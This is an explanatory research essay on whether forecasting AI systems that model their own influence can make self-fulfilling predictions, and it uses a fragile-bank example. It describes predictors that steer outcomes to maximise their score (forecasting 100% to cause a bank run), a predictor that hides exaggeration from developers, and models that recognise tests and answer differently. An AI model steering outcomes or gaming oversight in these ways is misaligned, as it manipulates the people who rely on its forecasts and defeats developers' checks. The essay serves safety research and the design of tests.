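| Training can satisfy the formal invariance | Required, with no proved method |
| C and R are small for serious harms | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
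| The predictor correctly judges the effects of each answer | Required, but an open problem |
| Many guarded releases are safe together | Assumed |

The link between the training code and the mathematics is one of the weaker points. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers use stop-gradients to prevent the loss on future consequences from changing the predictor's beliefs about the past, but they haven't worked out whether this satisfies their formal definition. They also acknowledge that the formal language they use to define the model doesn't yet include questions containing do(answer = q), though they outline how to add them. These gaps may be fixable, but for now the theorem doesn't fully cover the questions that the design relies on to handle its own influence.

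The 2026 paper reports no experiments but proposes some, such as training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R isn't small, while finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

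### Criticism and the move toward agents

Published criticism mostly addresses the design as a whole. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents, and that the method would fall short in both practice and theory. It also questions whether an AI system could predict the world without modelling itself. This objection is stronger against the 2025 proposal, which advised leaving the system out of its questions where possible. The 2026 design includes the system's answers in the world model, so the predictor can represent its influence. But this makes the objection about agent-like failures more relevant, because a predictor that models the effects of its answers has some of the information it would need to steer outcomes.

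The interviewer Wiblin reports that other critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. He also reports that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero is working on such extensions, which the 2026 theorem doesn't cover.

Lu and Bengio describe how an agent of this kind might work. People give the scaffold a goal, and it plans and proposes actions. Before the scaffold carries out an action, the predictor estimates the action's benefits and harms, such as the chance that a software patch fixes a vulnerability and the chance that it interrupts an essential service. Lu and Bengio would add independent checks, monitoring and human approval, because they don't expect one predictor to provide enough protection.

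In such a system, the predictor influences the world even if the public never reads its answers. Like the forecaster who talked the doctor out of surgery, it could mislead the scaffold by exaggerating the danger of patches whose effects are hard to predict. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward this exaggeration, but if it arose in some other way, the developers couldn't detect it from the records of completed patches. They would have to test some of the rejected patches in an isolated copy of the service.

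## Does an explicit model of its influence help a predictor to steer?

An explicit model of its influence can help a predictor to steer, but only if the predictor also has some process for picking answers by their effects. A consultation variable C, which records whether people read an answer, helps the predictor to learn the response map, but doesn't give it a reason to use the map in any particular way.

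The fragile bank has a 30% chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast. Two predictors both have the response map and expect people to read half of their answers. One revises its forecast until the forecast matches the chance of a run, and the other maximises its expected quadratic score. Both then learn that depositors will certainly read the next answer (C = 1).

| Predictor | Answer when it expects half to go unread | Answer once it knows that C = 1 | Chance of a run after that answer |
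|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the outcome | 24.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Maximises its score | 11.5% | 100% | 94.6% |

The same piece of information leads the first predictor to calm the depositors and the second to cause a panic.

A score maximiser can also learn to steer without an explicit model of its influence, as the value-learning system did by trial and error. But that takes forecasts about hundreds of real banks, and someone might notice the strange ones in the meantime. With an accurate model, the predictor can publish 100% the first time. So an explicit model lets a predictor that already tends to steer do so sooner and makes it harder to catch. The dispute is mostly about whether the model also helps to create that tendency.

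### Three habits that fit the same records

Much of this debate goes back to *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. In it, a prediction machine may be making its own predictions come true. An engineer reasons that the machine's answer is what it expects to observe. The probability of the observation, given the answer, would then always be one, and any answer would be correct by the machine's own estimate.

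John Maxwell replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) that a predictor can't take its answer as given while it is still working it out. He compared the predictor with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so the company would no longer be overvalued. The analyst then looks for a column that would still be true after people read it. Maxwell argued that this check is an extra step, which a predictor that only maps data to forecasts has no reason to perform. Such a predictor can model a machine just like itself as one more object in the world.

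In the comments, Lukas Finnveden objected that training would favour a predictor that finds fixed points, because its forecasts come true. It turned out that he and Maxwell had different kinds of training in mind. Finnveden agreed that the problem doesn't arise if developers train on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes and then freeze the model. His worry was about training on whatever happens after the model's own forecasts. Developers might think of this as ordinary supervised learning when it is closer to reinforcement learning. (As the bank example showed, the result then depends on whether the training code keeps its stop-gradient.)

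Training on past records never rewards influence, but it doesn't punish it either. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that the records contain no case in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, and also no case in which it should have had an effect but didn't. What the model does once people start reading its answers is therefore a question of how it generalises. At least three habits would fit the old records equally well:

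- Report the chance of a run if nobody reads the answer. For the fragile bank this is 30%.
- Report a figure that will match the chance of a run after people have read it. This is 10%, 60% or 90%.
- Report the figure with the best expected score. This is 100%.

On old records all three habits give the same answer, because nothing the model writes can change what happened.

Adding C to the records helps only partly. The model can then learn how depositors responded to other forecasters' published figures, so a habit of ignoring published forecasts would fit the data badly. But the model's own answer still changes nothing during training, so the habit of matching outcomes and the habit of maximising the score fit the records equally well. A developer who wants the model to match outcomes has to instil that habit some other way.

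Hubinger argued in the comments on Maxwell's post that a predictor may come to identify with its description of itself. If the training data contain enough information about the predictor that it has to model itself, it would store its method of prediction twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its world model. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and using the same machinery for both is simpler. Maxwell answered that a file-compression program doesn't get unusually good at compressing its own source code just because it "already knows about itself".

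Records of past answers make Hubinger's condition more likely to hold, since they are data about the predictor or its predecessors. But even if he is right, a predictor that recognises itself in its world model has only learned which forecasts are its own, and it could still keep matching its forecasts to outcomes.

### Self-fulfilling answers without self-awareness

Leaving C out doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described several ways a predictor could reach a fixed point without knowing it has any influence.

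One way for a system to reach a self-fulfilling forecast requires only that it believe some predictor is reliable. Suppose the newspaper's system is forecasting the bank's future and knows that depositors will consult a chatbot with an excellent record. It drafts a story in which the chatbot forecasts a 75% chance of a run, then works out that the chance would be 77%. A chatbot with that record should be right, so the system changes the chatbot's forecast to 77%. This changes the depositors' behaviour again, and the system keeps revising until the forecast matches the chance of a run. It might do all this without representing its own answer.

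A predictor can also get close to a fixed point by simulating itself, including its simulation of itself, and so on. If the innermost copy runs out of computing power and crashes, the copy above it predicts a world in which the predictor gave some default answer. The next copy up predicts how the world would respond to that prediction. Each level is equivalent to one round of retraining, so with enough levels the top copy's answer is close to a fixed point.

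The answers will also move along the same path if the newspaper asks the same question every day and tells the system what it published the day before. Two systems that see each other's forecasts can follow this path together, even if neither has any information about itself.

Demski pointed out in the comments on Maxwell's first post that people can help a predictor find a fixed point. Suppose someone often asks the predictor what they are going to do and then tends to do what it predicts. The predictions that work best as suggestions come true most often, so the person's behaviour becomes more regular and the predictor learns the regularity. A predictor that foresees this process may go straight to the predictions it would end with. Then part of the search for a fixed point happens inside the computation, though no one designed the predictor to do this.

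In another example, from Vanessa Kosoy, the predictor assumes that event A happens at some fixed rate and does not model the effect of its forecasts. Each round it announces A with probability equal to its current estimate of that rate, and otherwise announces B. A happens 99% of the time when the predictor announces A, and B always happens when it announces B. So if it announces A in a share *a* of all rounds, A happens in a share 0.99*a* of all rounds. The only fixed point is *a* = 0, so the predictor ends up always announcing B.

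This is ordinary retraining towards the only fixed point, though it looks like a preference for the more reliable prophecy. It is also extremely slow. If the predictor weighs all past rounds equally, halving the share of A takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as it has already seen. If announcing A made A happen only half the time, halving the share would take about four times as many.

The comment that won Maxwell's prize, by a user called Bunthut, gives a more worrying example. Suppose a predictor has picked up the crude belief that "the metal box on your desk" always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how hard they try to protect the records, which depends on what the box tells them. If they expect to lose the records, they will print more on paper and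 buy more paperclips, so the predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. Because the predictor is the box, it gives that answer, and the answer is accurate. The predictor has no goal of increasing paperclips, but its expectation about the answer determines the fixed point, as with the Scientist AI's prior over released answers.

### When a search for consistency favours certainty

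In most of these examples the predictor only makes its forecast agree with the result. This is less dangerous than maximising a score, because the process doesn't compare calm with panic. But some ways of searching for a consistent forecast do compare the two.

Maxwell gives the example of beam search, a method that extends many partial stories at once and keeps only the most probable. Suppose that in each story a trusted forecaster publishes a different probability of a run on the bank, and that all these forecasts are initially equally likely. The system then extends each story to include whether a run happens. By the bank's response map, the most probable complete story is a forecast of 100% followed by a run, because a run then has a 94.6% chance. The most probable story without a run starts with a forecast close to zero, after which there is a 91.9% chance that no run happens. If the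 system keeps only the most probable story, it predicts a run.

Suppose the search also rejects every story in which the forecast doesn't equal the resulting chance of a run. A forecast of 10% followed by calm and a forecast of 90% followed by a run now tie, each with a probability of 90%. The best story that starts with 60% has a probability of only 60%, so the search drops the fixed point with the least certain outcome. The search makes depositors predictable, without any reward for doing so, because it ranks forecasts by how probable the events after them are.

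Ordinary sampling doesn't have this effect. A system that samples the forecast first and then the outcome will produce a 60% forecast with the probability its model assigns to that forecast. Developers should therefore care about how a system searches for its answer as well as what it learned. A capable model that drafts several scenarios before answering and keeps the one that seems most plausible could be doing something like beam search, even if its developers only trained it to match outcomes.

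Hubinger and colleagues expect that a model which solves for fixed points and cares only about accuracy would look for one that is both stable and likely. Some predictable worlds are terrible; dead people, as Hubinger and colleagues note, are easier to predict than living ones. Even if people refused to carry out plans with obviously bad forecasts, this would rule out only the fixed points that *look* bad, and would favour predictable futures that seem attractive to whoever reads the forecast. The more accurately the model predicts its readers' reactions, the better it can find these futures. So knowledge of the response map is most dangerous in a predictor that already searches among possible answers.

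### Causal and evidential reasoning

Two predictors can both represent their influence correctly and still disagree about what counts as an effect of their answers. Decision theorists distinguish two ways of counting these effects. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, while evidential decision theory judges it by what you would expect to be true if you learned that you had done it.

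Suppose the newspaper's predictor is a copy of the model behind a popular chatbot. Depositors read only the chatbot's forecast, so the newspaper's answer doesn't affect what they do. But if the newspaper's copy answers 90%, the chatbot very probably did too.

A causal reasoner treats the chatbot's answer as given. If it expects the chatbot to answer 30%, it should answer 24.6%, because that is the chance of a run after depositors read 30%. But then it has to expect the same reasoning from the chatbot, so it revises again. It can stop only at a fixed point. An evidential reasoner instead compares what it would expect if both copies answered 10%, if both answered 90%, and so on. It answers 100%, because that answer has the best expected score.

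Treutlein and Hudson make this connection, and the condition they attach to it is important. Causal deliberation ends at a fixed point if the predictor believes that the outcome depends on its answer only in the way that one copy's answer depends on another's. If depositors read the predictor's own answer, the answer does cause their behaviour, and a causal reasoner that wants a high score will take this into account. For the fragile bank under the quadratic score, the results are:

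| What depositors read | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's own answer | 100% | 100% |
| Only an identical copy's answer | 10%, 60% or 90% | 100% |
| No forecast at all | 30% | 30% |

A predictor that knows that C = 1 is in the first row, so causal reasoning gives no protection in the case that C was meant to describe. It helps when developers set C to 0 but similar models still answer the public's questions, which puts the predictor in the second row. Hubinger and colleagues mention a variant that ignores even the direct effects of an answer on other agents. But they think it would be extremely hard to control which decision theory a model learns, if it is even right to describe a predictor as having one.

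Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem for human belief. In 2013, Hilary Greaves asked what it is rational to believe if you want your beliefs to be accurate and believing something affects whether it is true. In her causal theory, an agent deliberates until its belief settles, which Treutlein and Hudson relate to fixed points. They relate her evidential theory to the best-scoring answer.

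Greaves also found cases that none of the theories she considered handled well. In one, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's degree of belief that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there (x = 1), each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her total expected squared error is at least 2.5. If she is certain that no child is there (x = 0), all ten come out, and she can predict this correctly, so her total error is only 1, from the child she can see. A newspaper that scored its system on the total for many questions would create the same incentive to give one absurd answer that made the others easy.

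In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein defend the pursuit of accuracy against this sort of example by distinguishing between evaluating a state of belief and evaluating the act of adopting it. On their view, beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so Emily shouldn't get credit for a belief that changes the world to fit her other beliefs. A stop-gradient applies much the same idea to a machine.

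### Inspecting the variable and setting it to zero

If C is an explicit input, a developer can ask the same question twice, once with C = 0 and once with C = 1, and compare the answers. Any difference shows how the predictor uses its influence. Without such an input, information about that influence may be spread across the model's parameters, where it is much harder to find or switch off.

Leaving C out probably wouldn't stop a capable model from inferring its influence. Hubinger and colleagues had an early GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI. At the end, the model attributed the article to "an AI writer", but when they asked for the author's name at the start instead, it gave a human name. The model seems to have inferred from its own text that an AI had written it. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one transcript and fine-tuning may have taught the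 model to describe itself as an AI. But a model that can recognise AI-written text could also infer that a question marked "for tomorrow's front page" will have many readers.

The same kind of clue can lead the model to ignore the explicit variable. If the developer sets C to 0 but the question still mentions tomorrow's front page, the model may rely on the wording instead. The developer can test for this by keeping C at 0, changing only the remarks about publication, and seeing whether the forecast changes.

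Hubinger and colleagues considered getting a similar result by describing a world in which nobody reads the model's predictions. They worried that, because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI system. They suggested describing a world in which people had committed to let a random draw, like the counterfactual oracle's, decide whether they read the output, and the result was to ignore it. The model would then have an ordinary explanation, unless it gave weight to the possibility that someone had tampered with the draw.

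An explicit variable has an advantage here, because when C is set to 0 from outside, a model that handles interventions properly will not infer a reason why nobody read the answer. Whether a trained model can do this reliably is still an open problem, as LawZero acknowledges for its own design.

Setting C to 0 for one predictor doesn't remove other predictors. Hubinger and colleagues note that other AI systems may predict what the model would have written, and that people may act on those systems' answers, so the model's hypothetical answer would then still affect the outcome. They conclude that a safe question probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems. Maxwell likewise proposes asking what would happen if people ignored every highly accurate predictor.

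### What present models know about themselves

If steering requires a predictor to anticipate its own answers, current language models are poorly equipped for it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether nine models from six labs could predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. They tested three of the models both with and without extra reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each school or university subject, then asked the model to estimate these rates.

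| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

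The models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In some evaluations all the models behaved alike, so there was little to learn about any particular one. But in others most of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and the models still failed to predict it. The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones.

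Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so a tuned model was partly describing how it behaved before the tuning. This is a small example of performative prediction, with the model as both forecaster and subject.

These results support Maxwell's view that a predictor has no privileged knowledge of its own answers, but they give less reason to think it won't steer. The evaluations tested conduct such as flattery and rule-breaking, and a model might be better at anticipating its own forecasts. More importantly, steering doesn't require much self-knowledge. If a question states the published figure, the model only has to predict what depositors will do. In Maxwell's chatbot story, the model only needs a decent theory of how AI systems behave in general, and these models have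 that kind of knowledge.

Current forecasting models learn mostly from questions with known answers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, in which a model reads information from before some date and forecasts a later event. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for a low Brier score, which penalizes the gap between the forecast and the outcome. On questions from the betting site Polymarket, this training lowered the score of a model with 14 billion parameters from 0.214 to 0.197, about the same as that of OpenAI's much larger o1.

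The outcomes of these questions were already settled, so the training couldn't reward influence. But this sort of reinforcement learning has no stop-gradient, so if a developer used the same code on live questions and published the forecasts before the events happened, the updates would include the influence term.

Lee and colleagues also suggest using market prices from after the forecast as a training signal for unresolved questions. This is harmless with old prices, but if traders copied a live forecast, they would move the price towards it and improve the model's score even if the event was no more likely. Prices are probably much easier to influence than elections or recessions, so steering might appear early in models trained on them. Lee and colleagues call for more research on self-fulfilling forecasts, giving the example of a predicted recession that frightens investors.

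### A test that would tell the two views apart

If an explicit model of its influence only makes a predictor consistent, its answers should move to fixed points when it learns that people will read them. If that model helps it to steer, its answers should move towards whatever makes the outcome more certain. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by choosing response maps for which they lead to different answers.

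Hubinger and colleagues proposed a simple version. The experimenter tells a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, and checks whether the model favours simple experiments. The experimenter then varies C by repeating the question but telling the model that people will ignore the answer. To separate consistency from steering, the experimenter should also vary the response map and state it in the question.

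Suppose every question is about an invented event that has a 50% chance of happening if nobody reads the forecast. The table gives the answers each habit would produce if people do read the forecast, with the best score calculated under the quadratic rule.

| Stated chance of the event after a forecast of p | Ignores its influence | Seeks consistency | Seeks the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, whatever p is | 50% | 60% | 60% |
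| 9% plus 0.85p | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 6% plus 0.85p | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 100% for p up to 80%, then one point lower for each extra point | 50% | 90% | 80% |

With C = 0, the right answer is 50% in every row.

Overconfidence could easily be mistaken for steering, and the last row helps to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues warn that enough training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, even when the forecasts have no influence. An overconfident model would answer 100% in the second row and look as though it were steering. In the last row, however, overconfidence would push the answer above 90%, while a model that was steering would lower it to 80%, which makes the event certain. The first row is another check, because the forecast there has no effect once people have read it.

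The experimenter should first ask the model what would happen after several stated forecasts. A model that can't work this out lacks the response map, and its answers would be no evidence about steering. In another version of the test, the experimenter would tell the model to maximise its expected score. If it answers 100%, 0% and 80% when told to do this, but 60%, 40% and 90% when simply asked for an accurate probability, it can steer but doesn't in the second case.

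A few dozen answers would be enough to detect a complete switch from one habit to another, but a slight tendency would take more. If a model's answers to the same question typically vary by about 10 points, reliably detecting a 2-point shift would take roughly 400 answers in each version.

A model might recognise the test and answer differently elsewhere, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that behavioural tests like these can't rule out deception. Stating the map in the question also limits the test to how a model reasons about influence. To test what a model learns from records, a developer could train two copies of a small model on the same simulated banks, including C in the data for only one. Both copies would then publish forecasts, with no further training, to simulated depositors who react to them. If only the copy trained with C gave more extreme answers than consistency requires,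 the explicit variable would be helping it to steer.
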